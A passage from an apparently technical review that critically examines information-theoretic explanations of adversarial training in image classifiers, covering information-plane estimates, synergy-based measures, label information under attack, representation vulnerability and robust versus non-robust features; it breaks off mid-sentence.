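Lower accuracy alone would account for some lost label information. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues got 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the predicted label carries 2.89 bits about the true label after normal training and 2.37 bits after adversarial training. Hidden layers may hold more label information than the prediction does, but one would expect a drop of roughly half a bit from the accuracy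 figures, without any special effect of robustness. Zhang and colleagues recorded accuracy and loss for every epoch but didn't compare networks with the same accuracy or loss.

Slower fitting could produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as more difficult. If information rises as a network fits its data, comparing the two networks at the same epoch compares them at different stages of learning. A gap at epoch 200 is better evidence than a gap at epoch 20, but it isn't conclusive, because the adversarially trained network may still be fitting the data less well. Useful checks would be to compare the networks at equal training loss, or to train the slower one until its information estimates stopped changing.

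Then there is activation scale, which changes both estimates even when a network separates the images exactly as before. Adversarial training gives the final layer a reason to produce smaller outputs. Take a network that chooses between two classes and always gives its choice a lead of m over the alternative. The usual training loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the best lead depends on the share q of training images that the network gets right:

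$$m = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The best lead is 6.9 for a network that classifies 99.9% of images correctly and 1.4 for one that classifies 80% correctly. Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked images, which the network gets wrong more often, so the network's leads should be smaller. Its outputs on clean images would probably shrink as well.

Suppose the final layer places the images in ten tight, equally sized clusters, one per class, with every pair of clusters 7 units apart. With a noise variance of 0.1, the lower kernel bound gives 3.32 bits for both input and label information. If the clusters are only 1.4 units apart, it gives 2.5 bits for both. The estimates move left and down, as in the experiment, even though every image stays in the same cluster.

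There is no sign of a control for this. *MI_flow_in_forward.py* and *training_std_mnist.py*, a smaller script in the same collection that trains a network normally on MNIST, both pass each layer's raw outputs to the estimator. Any adjustment would therefore have to happen inside the estimator, and Zhang and colleagues' formulas for it include none. An adaptive estimator, like those in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, would have been a natural check.

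This doesn't prove that scale caused the gap, because Zhang and colleagues don't report activation sizes, and adversarial training could in principle make hidden-layer activations larger. But the agreement between their three estimates adds little support, since all three depend on distance in the same way. After analysing the formulas, they themselves conclude that the estimates describe the geometry of a layer's outputs, and they plan to use more accurate estimators in future. The safest reading of their result is that adversarial training brought representations closer together on a fixed scale.

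A network with built-in noise would give a cleaner test, because its input information is finite. The same collection of code includes *MI_flow_in_VIB.py*, which sets up this test on MNIST. The network maps each image to a Gaussian distribution over 256 values and trains either on clean images or on images changed by a seven-step attack within a limit of 45/255. The script calculates an upper bound on input information and a lower bound on label information, but the 2022 preprint contains no results from it.

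Even there, a lower label bound for an adversarially trained network would not necessarily mean that it holds less information about the label. The bound equals log₂10 minus the average classification loss in bits, so it drops whenever the network becomes less confident in its correct answers.

### A measure based on synergy

In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) argued that the standard quantities miss how a network combines its inputs. They built a new measure from synergy, the information that several inputs carry only in combination. The standard example is the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. If both inputs are fair coin flips, knowing one doesn't help predict the output, but the two together determine it.

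For n input features, such as pixels, they define synergy as

$$\mathrm{Syn}(X\to Y) = I(X;Y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I(X^{-i};Y) + I(X^{i};Y)\right)$$

Here Xⁱ is a single feature and X⁻ⁱ is all the others. The formula starts with the information the whole input gives about Y. It then subtracts the information Xⁱ gives alone and the information X⁻ⁱ gives, averaged over all features.

The generalised bottleneck puts a similar sum in place of input information. Westphal and colleagues call it the complexity term:

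$$C = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I(X^{-i};Q) + I(X^{i};Q)\right)$$

Q stands for pairs of predicted and true labels, weighted by how often each pair occurs relative to chance. With two equally common classes and 80% accuracy in each, a correct pair has a weight of 1.6 and an incorrect pair a weight of 0.4. This weighting makes the measure emphasize how the inputs produce correct answers. If every prediction is correct, Q is the same as the label.

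Three small cases show how the term behaves. Each has two binary inputs and an output with 1 bit of entropy:

| How the output depends on the inputs | Complexity term | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two independent inputs | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Copy of the first of two independent inputs | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Copy of two inputs that are always equal | 1 bit | −1 bit |

The complexity term is high when single features, or incomplete sets of them, are enough to predict the answer. Because the term relates the input directly to the output, a network has one such plane for the whole of training instead of one per layer. The term therefore doesn't measure how much of the image a hidden representation keeps, and a change in it can't confirm or refute the claim that robust networks keep less.

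A low complexity term doesn't guarantee robustness either. XOR has the lowest in the table, yet flipping either input always changes its output. Westphal and colleagues argue that synergistic functions generalise better, partly because their outputs carry less information about noise in the input. But XOR's output carries little information about a flip only because someone who sees the output doesn't know what it would otherwise have been, whereas an attacker who knows the original input can work that out.

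### Attack strength on MNIST

To connect the measure to adversarial examples, Westphal and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units on MNIST. At each training step, a one-step attack moved every pixel by the full limit in the direction that raised the loss. They used limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The networks minimized the average of the losses on clean and attacked images over 10,000 epochs. Every 250 epochs, the researchers estimated information by binning with 30 bins. They used the last hidden layer for the standard measure.

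The network learned normally with an attack limit of 0.01 but had great difficulty learning with a limit of 1.0. The standard estimate of input information differed little between attack strengths, but the synergy-based complexity term stayed high at 1.0 and fell quickly in the networks that trained properly. Westphal and colleagues conclude that their measure tracks adversarial vulnerability and the standard one does not.

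The contrast depends heavily on the largest perturbation limit, 1.0, which spans the full range of pixel values. After clipping to that range, a pixel raised by 1.0 always becomes 1, and a pixel lowered by 1.0 always becomes 0. The attack does this to every pixel with a nonzero gradient, so it replaces nearly the whole digit with a black-and-white pattern of gradient signs. Any trace of the digit survives only because the gradient depends on the image and its label. Even a limit of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier could be robust at 1.0.

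These patterns account for half the training objective of a network trained at that limit. Its complexity term stays high, which shows that the measure responds when training goes badly, but not that it detects vulnerability to small changes. Comparing the networks trained at 0.01 and 0.1 comes closer to the usual meaning of robustness, but there is no normally trained network to compare them with. Westphal and colleagues also report no test of these networks against PGD, which can defeat networks trained on one-step attacks.

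The standard measure's failure to separate the networks may also reflect the binning more than the information the networks keep. Twenty units with 30 bins each allow more than 10²⁹ patterns, so the estimate stays near its ceiling for any attack strength unless most units are close to −1 or 1. Westphal and colleagues chose binning because they needed estimates throughout training, other methods would have been too slow, and they wanted relative trends more than exact values.

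The new measure also depends on the estimator. When Westphal and colleagues repeated several experiments with kernel density estimation, compression still appeared for simple functions and across different activation functions. But on CIFAR-10, the patterns that binning had shown in deep residual networks were no longer interpretable. A third method, which assumes that the variables are jointly Gaussian after a transformation, gave no interpretable pattern there either. They didn't repeat the adversarial experiment with either alternative. Their proof that the standard bottleneck objective can never exceed the new one assumes perfect training accuracy, which fits poorly when a network has difficulty classifying inputs attacked at a limit of 1.0.

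### Larger networks

Both adversarial experiments used small networks. Westphal and colleagues traced the information planes of residual networks with up to 110 layers and of BERT, a transformer for text, but didn't train them adversarially. No later study seems to have compared the information planes of normally and adversarially trained large image classifiers or vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. However, a study that used different terms would be easy to miss.

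Other research has compared the training methods without information planes. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) uses information theory to study adversarial training. It builds partly on Terzi and colleagues, who concluded that adversarial training reduces information. Their conclusion concerns the information that remains when noise is added to a network's weights, so it doesn't depend on the choice of bins for a layer's outputs.

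## How an attack changes the information in a representation

PGD attacks make a normally trained network mislabel most images, yet Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same information curves for attacked images as for clean ones. A network can get labels wrong without losing information about them. For example, if it always labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats, the correct label can be worked out from its answer.

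### Full label information at zero accuracy

Suppose an attack makes a ten-class network predict class 1 for every image of class 0, class 2 for every image of class 1, and so on, with class 0 predicted for class 9. Every prediction is wrong, but anyone who knows the rule can recover the true label by shifting each prediction back by one. With balanced classes, the predictions carry all 3.32 bits of information about the label, as they would at 100% accuracy.

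Less information survives if the errors are less predictable. If an attack instead spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes and accuracy is zero, an observer who sees a prediction of "3" learns only that the image isn't a 3. That is log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits, of information.

| Accuracy under attack | Errors always go to the next class | Errors spread over all wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
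| 100% | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 50% | 2.32 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 10% | 2.85 bits | 0 bits |
| 0% | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits |

When all errors go to the next class, label information falls by at most one bit. The largest drop occurs at 50% accuracy, where each prediction leaves two equally likely labels.

Binning and kernel estimates of label information don't measure whether the network's predictions are correct, because neither formula includes them. If an attack swapped the positions of the cat and dog images in the representation, the distances between images would stay the same, and so would the kernel estimates. Label information stays high as long as the attacked images of each class remain close together and apart from the other classes.

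PGD is less orderly than this because it only searches for changes that raise the loss, and the resulting wrong class can differ from image to image. Zhang and colleagues don't report which wrong classes their attacked images were assigned to, so this kind of relabelling is a plausible but unestablished explanation for their curves. Hidden layers may also separate groups that the final prediction merges. For example, a network might label both attacked cats and attacked dogs as frogs while an earlier layer still separates them. In the first layers, a change of at most 8/255 per pixel may be too small, compared with the differences between images, to affect the estimates much.

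An attack can also make the label easier to read, because the attacker usually computes the perturbation from the true label. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using batches in which half the images carried a one-step attack based on the true label. The network then correctly labelled 76.6% of clean images but 88.7% of images attacked in the same way, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. It had learned to recognise the attack's pattern, which depended on the label. When the attack instead pushed images towards the least likely class, which doesn't require the true label, accuracy was 73.4% on attacked images and 77.3% on clean ones.

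Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. If an image already determines its label, the perturbation can't add label information in the strict sense, but it can put the label in a form the network can use more easily. The effect disappeared with many-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied, so it probably doesn't explain the curves Zhang and colleagues got with seven-step PGD.

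### Label information against attack strength

Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, measured the relabelling effect. They applied increasingly strong perturbations to 1,000 test images from SVHN, the house-number photographs. They took the predicted class as T, instead of a hidden layer. Estimating its label information requires only a ten-by-ten table of predictions and true labels, with no bin width or noise level to choose. With 1,000 images, the estimate is only about 0.06 bits too high when predictions and labels are unrelated.

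One experiment compared two small convolutional networks, one trained with weight decay and one without. On clean images, the network with weight decay had 2.50 bits of label information and 90% accuracy, while the other had 2.75 bits and 94%. The maximum possible label information was about 3.2 bits, because some digits are more common than others in SVHN.

One attack shifted each digit toward the next. As it grew stronger, accuracy fell to zero in both networks, while label information fell and then rose to its maximum. Under an attack aimed at every wrong class in turn, label information fell to zero and then settled at about 0.2 bits, close to the 0.15 bits expected when classes are balanced and errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes. Label information and accuracy reached zero together only under random noise.

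Galloway and colleagues proposed the shape of these curves as a measure of robustness. With weight decay, label information declined and recovered more gradually under the shift attack. It also fell less from its starting value to its lowest point, by about 0.50 bits compared with 0.75 without weight decay. By these figures, both networks fell to about 2 bits, so the more gradual change is better evidence of robustness than the smaller drop, which occurred only because the network with weight decay started lower.

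The information reaches its maximum whenever an attack reliably hits its target, whatever the images look like, so the recovery alone doesn't support their further interpretation that the altered images had become legitimate members of the target class. In a second, more relevant test, they altered random noise until each network was fully confident that it showed a chosen digit. The digits were clearly visible in the images made with the weight-decay network, but only some were visible, and faintly, in those made with the other network.

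The 2018 experiment compares training with and without weight decay, so it can't show how adversarial training changes the curves. It is still useful for showing that accuracy and label information can diverge completely under attack.

### The cross-entropy estimate

One common estimate of label information does register wrong answers. A classifier gives each class a probability, and its usual training loss, the cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label. Subtracting this loss from the entropy of the labels gives

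$$\hat I(T;Y) = H(Y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log_2\frac{1}{q(y_i\mid t_i)}$$

where q(yᵢ|tᵢ) is the probability the network gives to image i's true label. The average loss can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, H(Y|T), except through chance in a small sample. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on label information.

Under the shift attack, that bound can be far below the true value. Suppose the network gives 0.1% probability to the right class of every attacked image. Its loss is log₂1000, or 9.97 bits, so the estimate is 3.32 − 9.97 = −6.65 bits. The true value is still 3.32 bits, and mutual information can't be negative. The estimate is so low because it measures how well the network's own output layer predicts the label. An output layer that shifted every answer back by one would bring the estimate close to 3.32 bits.

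Some defences are designed to correct the wrong labels that attacks produce. In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, for example, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to map these labels back to the true ones.

Cluster-based and cross-entropy-based estimates can thus move in opposite directions under the same attack. The cluster estimate stays high if the classes remain separate, while the cross-entropy estimate falls as soon as the network becomes confident in the wrong class. When two studies disagree about whether attacks destroy label information, it helps to check first which estimate each study used.

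### Detectors of AI-generated images

In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that traced the information planes, based a more recent account of adversarial training on the cross-entropy estimate. They studied classifiers that separate real photographs from AI-generated images. An attacker can make a fake pass as real by adding small perturbations, so adversarial training would be an obvious defence.

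Adversarial training mostly failed on CNNSpot, a detector of generated images. After normal training on 360,000 real and 360,000 generated images, CNNSpot was 99.89% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under PGD. After adversarial training with a limit of 8/255, it was 50.63% accurate on clean images and 49.9% accurate under PGD, about the same as guessing. Lowering the training limit to 1/255 didn't help. The loss stayed around 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss of a network that gives each class a probability of one half.

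UnivFD, a detector built on a large pretrained image model, was an exception to this collapse. After training with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it could still tell real images from fake with 95.49% accuracy on clean images. But the training added no robustness, and accuracy under the PGD attack was 0%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by adversarially training a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on two tasks and tracking label information at each step. On generated images, label information stayed near zero for both clean and attacked inputs. Training did not collapse when the task was telling dogs from cats, so having only two classes can't be the cause.

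However, this estimate of label information is the label entropy minus the loss. Two balanced classes have an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, so a loss stuck at 0.69 nats gives an estimate of zero. The estimate therefore restates the collapse and can't explain it. The features might even retain label information that the output layer doesn't use. Real and fake images overlap in plots of the features, which is evidence against this, but training a new classifier on the frozen features would be a stronger test.

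A simpler possible explanation is that the traces that distinguish generated images are so faint that an attacker can reverse nearly any answer based on them. Training can then find nothing better than a detector that always answers "50% real", which has a loss of 1 bit that no attack can raise. The very small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD failed in a similar way, by predicting one class for every image.

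The normally trained detectors are a real case of relabelling. Under attacks that used the network's gradients, the attacked real and fake images formed two well-separated clusters, each with the wrong label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used this to build a defence that flags suspicious inputs, mainly by how confident the detector is, and reverses the detector's answer for them. On CNNSpot this raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 100%, so the attack had not removed the label information. However, the defence depends on recognising attacked images, and neither of the two attacks designed to evade it, a weaker PGD and a low-confidence attack, targeted the whole procedure.

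### Whether an attack can remove label information

The same study splits label information under attack into two parts. Write T for the representation of the clean image, T′ for that of the attacked image and ΔT for the difference, so that T′ = T + ΔT. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose that

$$I(T';Y) \approx I(T;Y) + I(\Delta T;Y\mid T)$$

The last term is the information that the shift adds about the label when the clean representation is already known. The paper treats the two terms as competing goals of adversarial training and attributes the collapse to a trade-off between them.

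Taken as an equality, the formula has the strange consequence that no attack could reduce the label information in a representation, because conditional mutual information can't be negative.

For example, suppose the representation T is +1 for every real image and −1 for every fake, with the two equally common. An attack that subtracts T from itself moves every representation to 0. The clean representation has 1 bit of label information, and the shift adds none, because T already determines both the shift and the label. The formula therefore gives 1 bit for the attacked representation, but the true value is 0 because every image now has the same representation. An attack that subtracts 2T instead swaps the two classes. Accuracy is then zero, but the attacked representation still has 1 bit of label information, so the formula is correct.

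The error comes from an assumption in the proof, that knowing the sum T + ΔT is about as good as knowing T and ΔT separately. The pair determines the sum, but the sum doesn't determine the pair. The exact relation follows from the data processing inequality:

$$I(T';Y) \le I(T;Y) + I(\Delta T;Y\mid T)$$

An attack can therefore leave any amount of label information from zero up to this limit. The last term is zero if the clean representation already determines the label, as it does when every image has its own representation and a single correct label. In that case, an attack can only preserve or remove label information. This fits better with the view in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021) that attacks corrupt part of the information linking labels to the natural structure of images.

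There is a further problem with how Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimate the last term. They subtract the loss on attacked images from the loss on clean ones, so any attack that raises the loss makes the estimate negative, although the quantity itself can't be. For example, a clean loss of 0.2 bits and an attacked loss of 0.9 bits give −0.7 bits. They found the term to be low on both tasks and concluded that adversarial training forces perturbations to behave like random noise unrelated to the label. But a value near zero shows only that the attack hardly changed the loss, which is true of a robust network and also of one that ignores its input.

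### Representation vulnerability

A different approach is to search for the attack that destroys the most information, and to use that loss as a measure of weakness. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, defined the representation vulnerability of a network as the largest drop in input information that an attacker can cause:

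$$\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon = \sup_{X'}\left[\,I(T;X) - I(T';X')\,\right]$$

X′ stands for the images after the attacker moves each one by at most ε, T′ for their representations, and sup for the largest value over all such attacks. The definition doesn't use labels. Rescaling the representation doesn't change the defined quantity, though it does change the fixed-scale estimates from binning and kernels.

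Zhu and colleagues first solved a simple case with two equally common classes. The images in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and the two distributions are centred on opposite sides of zero. The representation is a single sign, plus or minus, depending on which side of a line through zero the image falls. On clean data the two signs are equally common, so input information is 1 bit. The attacker lowers it by pushing all the images in the same direction, which makes one sign more common.

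They related this drop to the adversarial gap A, the amount by which the attack lowers the accuracy of the best classifier that uses the sign. If h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, then

$$1 - h\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac{A}{2}\right) \;\le\; \mathrm{RV}_\epsilon \;\le\; 1 - h\left(\tfrac12 - A\right)$$

(The printed theorem reverses the two limits, but the probabilities in its proof give this order.) If each class centre is one standard deviation from the line and the attacker can move images by the same distance, accuracy drops by 34 percentage points, from 84% to 50%. The formula gives a vulnerability between 0.09 and 0.37 bits, and the exact value is 0.17 bits.

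In this example, different attacks cause the most errors and remove the most input information. The attack that causes the most errors pushes the two classes in opposite directions, each towards the other. Accuracy falls to 50% and label information to zero, but the two signs remain equally common, so input information stays at 1 bit. The attack that removes the most input information pushes every image in the same direction, lowering input information to 0.83 bits. Vulnerability and the accuracy gap still rise together in this model because both depend on how many images lie near the line, even though different attacks cause them.

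### A lower bound on adversarial risk

For general data, Zhu and colleagues proved a weaker result. Adversarial risk is the share of images for which some perturbation within the limit leads to a wrong label. Let J be the input information that remains under the most destructive attack, which equals I(T;X) minus the vulnerability. For K equally common classes, and with J in bits, every classifier built on the representation satisfies

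$$\text{adversarial risk} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{J + 1}{\log_2 K}$$

The proof first rewrites adversarial risk as the highest error rate over all the sets of attacked images X′ that the limit allows. By Fano's inequality, a prediction that carries I bits about one of K equally likely labels is wrong with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂K. The data processing inequality then limits I. The prediction depends on the attacked image only through its representation, so it can't carry more information about the label than the representation carries about the attacked image. Choosing the attack that minimizes the representation's information about the attacked image gives the bound.

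Input information enters the bound on risk with a minus sign, so the bound falls as more of that information survives an attack. Under the bottleneck hypothesis, by contrast, a robust network benefits from keeping less information. The theorem shows only that a representation that can lose too much information under attack can't support a robust classifier, and it gives no reason to think that discarding information helps.

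High surviving information isn't sufficient for robustness either. A representation that copies the image keeps as much information as possible under any attack, but a classifier built on it may or may not be robust. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory (2024)* restates the theorem as meaning that lower vulnerability reduces the lower bound on adversarial risk and therefore improves robustness. But the bound is sure to fall only if the information about clean inputs stays the same, and even then robustness may not improve, because the risk can be far above the bound. For example, a representation that gives every image the same value has zero vulnerability, the best possible score, but with ten classes its classifier is wrong 90% of the time.

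The bound is also loose, because it replaces label information with input information, which can be much larger. With ten classes, it limits robust accuracy as follows:

| Input information left under the worst attack | Highest robust accuracy the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 30% |
| 1 bit | 60% |
| 1.56 bits | 77% |
| 2.32 bits or more | 100% |

The bound places no limit on accuracy when the representation keeps more than 2.32 bits of information about the label. Distinguishing all ten classes takes 3.32 bits, so the bound can't limit the accuracy of a network that keeps the classes fully distinct under every attack. Even at zero bits, it allows 30% accuracy, although guessing yields only 10%. With two classes, as in the detectors of generated images, the bound never limits accuracy, because log₂2 is 1 and the right-hand side can't be positive.

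Where clean input information is infinite, vulnerability is infinite or undefined, but the theorem may still apply because its bound depends only on J. An attacker who can steer many different images to exactly the same outputs may be able to make J finite.

### What the neural estimator found

Zhu and colleagues estimated these quantities with a method called MINE, which trains a second network to score pairs of images and representations. The scoring network learns to give high scores S to matched pairs and low scores to mismatched ones, and the estimate is

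$$\hat I = \max_{S}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[S] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\left[e^{S}\right]\right\}$$

This estimate equals the true mutual information if the scoring network is perfect and the data unlimited, and a weaker scoring network gives a lower value. To find the worst case, they alternated between training the scoring network and altering the images with projected gradient descent to lower the estimate.

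They applied it to the final layer of several network designs on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Their published accuracy limits show that the estimates are in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input information | up to 1.25 nats (1.80 bits) | up to 1.75 nats (2.52 bits) |
| Input information under the worst attack found | near 0 | up to 1.08 nats (1.56 bits) |
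| Robust accuracy the bound allows | about 30% | about 75% |
| Accuracy under attack | near 0% | about 50% |

Attacks removed nearly all the estimated input information from normally trained networks but left a good deal in adversarially trained ones. Across the networks, including some trained with a smaller limit of 2/255, lower vulnerability was associated with a smaller gap between clean and attacked accuracy. In one small network, the vulnerability of single units also differed between the two training methods as early as the second convolutional layer.

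These results are compatible with the nearly unchanged curves that Zhang and colleagues found under PGD. They used PGD to raise the classification loss, whereas Zhu and colleagues searched for perturbations that lower the information estimate. As the two-class example shows, an attack can ruin accuracy without changing how much information the representation keeps about the input.

The accuracy limits are uncertain. The highest is 77.0%, for an adversarially trained DenseNet121, and Zhu and colleagues took it as evidence that even this network's representation was too weak to support a satisfactory classifier. But a valid limit requires an estimate of the surviving information that is certain not to be too low, and MINE tends to underestimate. The search for the worst attack can also miss more destructive perturbations, which would make the estimate too high, so the two errors may partly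 cancel.

Accuracy on clean images suggests that the estimates are too low. The study's small network reached 86.3% with normal training. The exact form of Fano's inequality implies that a classifier with that accuracy on ten balanced classes carries at least 2.31 bits about the label, and information about the input can't be lower than information about the label. But the highest clean estimate for any normally trained network was 1.80 bits, so the small network's estimate was at least half a bit too low. If the estimate for DenseNet121 under attack is too low by 0.76 bits, the bound doesn't rule anything out for that network either.

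The same shortfall affects the comparison between training methods. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the highest estimate was larger after adversarial training than after normal training, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with binning and kernels. MINE can adapt to the scale of the activations, so smaller activations alone shouldn't lower its estimates. The disagreement is therefore a reason to doubt that adversarial training reduces input information in general. But it is weak evidence that adversarial training increases input information, because the normally trained networks are the ones whose estimates fall below the minimum their accuracy requires.

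## Which image features carry the information, and how many there are

Two networks can keep the same amount of information about their inputs but draw it from different features. Each could hold 8 bits, for example, one mostly about outlines and the other mostly about fine texture. If small pixel changes can alter the texture but not the outlines, the second network will be much easier to fool. So even if the estimators agreed on how adversarial training changes the total number of bits, an explanation of robustness would still need to identify which features those bits describe.

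### Robust and non-robust features

The usual definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

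$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the label on clean images but not under attack. Suppose one feature records an animal's outline and another its fur, each as +1 or −1, and each matches the label for 90% of images. Both have a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If no allowed perturbation can change the outline feature, its usefulness under attack is still 0.8. If the attacker can always set the fur feature to the wrong value, its usefulness under attack is −1. Yet each feature carries 0.53 bits about the label on clean images, so measuring that information can't show which feature is robust.

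Ilyas and colleagues also worked out how adversarial training treats such features in a simple case. Each class follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. The best classifier weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ, so a feature that varies little within a class gets a large weight. Training against a weak ℓ2 attack learns the same centres but replaces Σ with

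$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the strength of the attack.

For example, let the outline feature have class centres at ±1 and a variance of 1, and let the fur feature have centres at ±0.1 and a variance of 0.0025. Fur separates the classes better, because its centres are two standard deviations from zero, while the outline's are only one. Normal training gives fur a weight of 40 and the outline a weight of 1. With 1/λ = 0.1, adversarial training gives them weights of 0.85 and 0.84. Moving the fur feature by 0.2, from one class centre to the other, changes the normally trained classifier's score by 8, more than enough to reverse a typical score of 5. After adversarial training, the same move changes the score by 0.17. However, accuracy on unaltered images drops from 98.7% to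 86.4%, because the classifier hardly uses its most informative feature.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain useful non-robust features by training networks on data that looked mislabelled. For each training image, they picked a target class at random, added a small perturbation that made a normally trained network choose that class, and changed the image's label to match. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", with only the perturbation linking the picture to its label. They trained new networks normally on these images and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

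In a harder version, the original class determined the target, so every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that relied on the pictures' visible content would learn this false rule and misclassify ordinary dogs.

| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
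| Perturbed images, target set by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The perturbations therefore carried information about the target classes, in patterns that people can't see. When the targets are random, a little of the accuracy may come from robust features, because a perturbation can also slightly strengthen the target class's robust features. That can't explain the accuracy in the last row of the table, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

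Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a data set containing only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's second-to-last layer responded as it did to a training image. Networks trained normally on these images were fairly accurate and had some robustness. When the images were built using a normally trained network instead, the new networks had almost no robustness.

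That robustness turned out to be modest. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the construction on CIFAR-10 and tested the networks with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. With perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy under attack was about 12%, far below what adversarial training achieves. Either the construction leaves non-robust features in the images or the vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone.

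Li and colleagues also questioned whether non-robust features should count as real features. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust data sets with three methods that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, and then fitted a linear classifier to the representations. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all the methods they tried was 0.79 for the robust data and 0.31 for the non-robust data. In the original experiments, which used labels, the two data sets had been almost equally useful.

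The non-robust images still contain label information, since training with labels extracted it. Training without labels does little to favor faint patterns that predict the class but account for very little of the image. The result shows that whether a network learns non-robust features depends on its training objective.

### Weakening texture and shape

A non-robust feature is defined by what an attacker can change, not by how it looks. Zhang and colleagues tested the more visual idea that normally trained networks mainly extract texture and adversarially trained ones mainly extract shape. They distorted images in two ways and measured how the information estimates changed.

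To weaken texture, they pushed each pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards the ends of the scale:

$$v' = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

A saturation level of p = 2 leaves the image unchanged, and the other levels tested were 8, 16, 64 and 1,024. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at level 8 and 0.998 at level 1,024. At the highest level, nearly every value is close to 0 or 1, so gradual shading disappears while strong outlines remain.

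To weaken shape cues, they cut each image into a k × k grid of patches and shuffled them, with k equal to 2, 4 or 8. At k = 8, a CIFAR-10 image becomes 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. They fed the distorted images, both clean and attacked, to fully trained WideResNets for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and calculated the lower kernel bound for each layer.

In the last layer of the adversarially trained networks, both input and label information fell as the patches got smaller, but only slightly as saturation rose. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these networks depend on shape. In the normally trained networks, saturation lowered last-layer input information more than shuffling did, which fits a preference for texture, but label information followed no simple pattern.

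Zhang and colleagues suggest that the distortions can hurt a normally trained network by destroying texture that belongs to the true class, and help it by destroying misleading texture that an attack added. This explanation is plausible, but it would fit a rise, a fall or no change in label information, so the measurements can't confirm it.

The distortions also don't separate texture from shape, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Cutting the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels breaks up any texture whose pattern is larger than a patch, and adds 14 straight borders across the image. Strong saturation can create texture. If a plain grey wall has values between 0.49 and 0.51, saturation level 1,024 turns it into speckles of almost pure black and white. Strong saturation can also greatly amplify an adversarial perturbation in mid-grey areas and erase it in bright or dark ones.

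The last layer's estimates may also fall because both kinds of distorted image are unlike anything in the training data. A network may be less confident on such images, which lowers the kernel estimate whichever cue the network was using. Images that combine the outline of one class with the texture of another would give a cleaner test, because the network's answer would show which cue it had used.

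### Sorting channels by the noise they tolerate

Instead of distorting the image, Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, looked for robust and non-robust features inside the network. They used adversarially trained networks and focused on the last convolutional layer, whose outputs form channels, one per filter. For each image they added Gaussian noise to every channel and adjusted the noise variance σₖ² of each channel k to minimise

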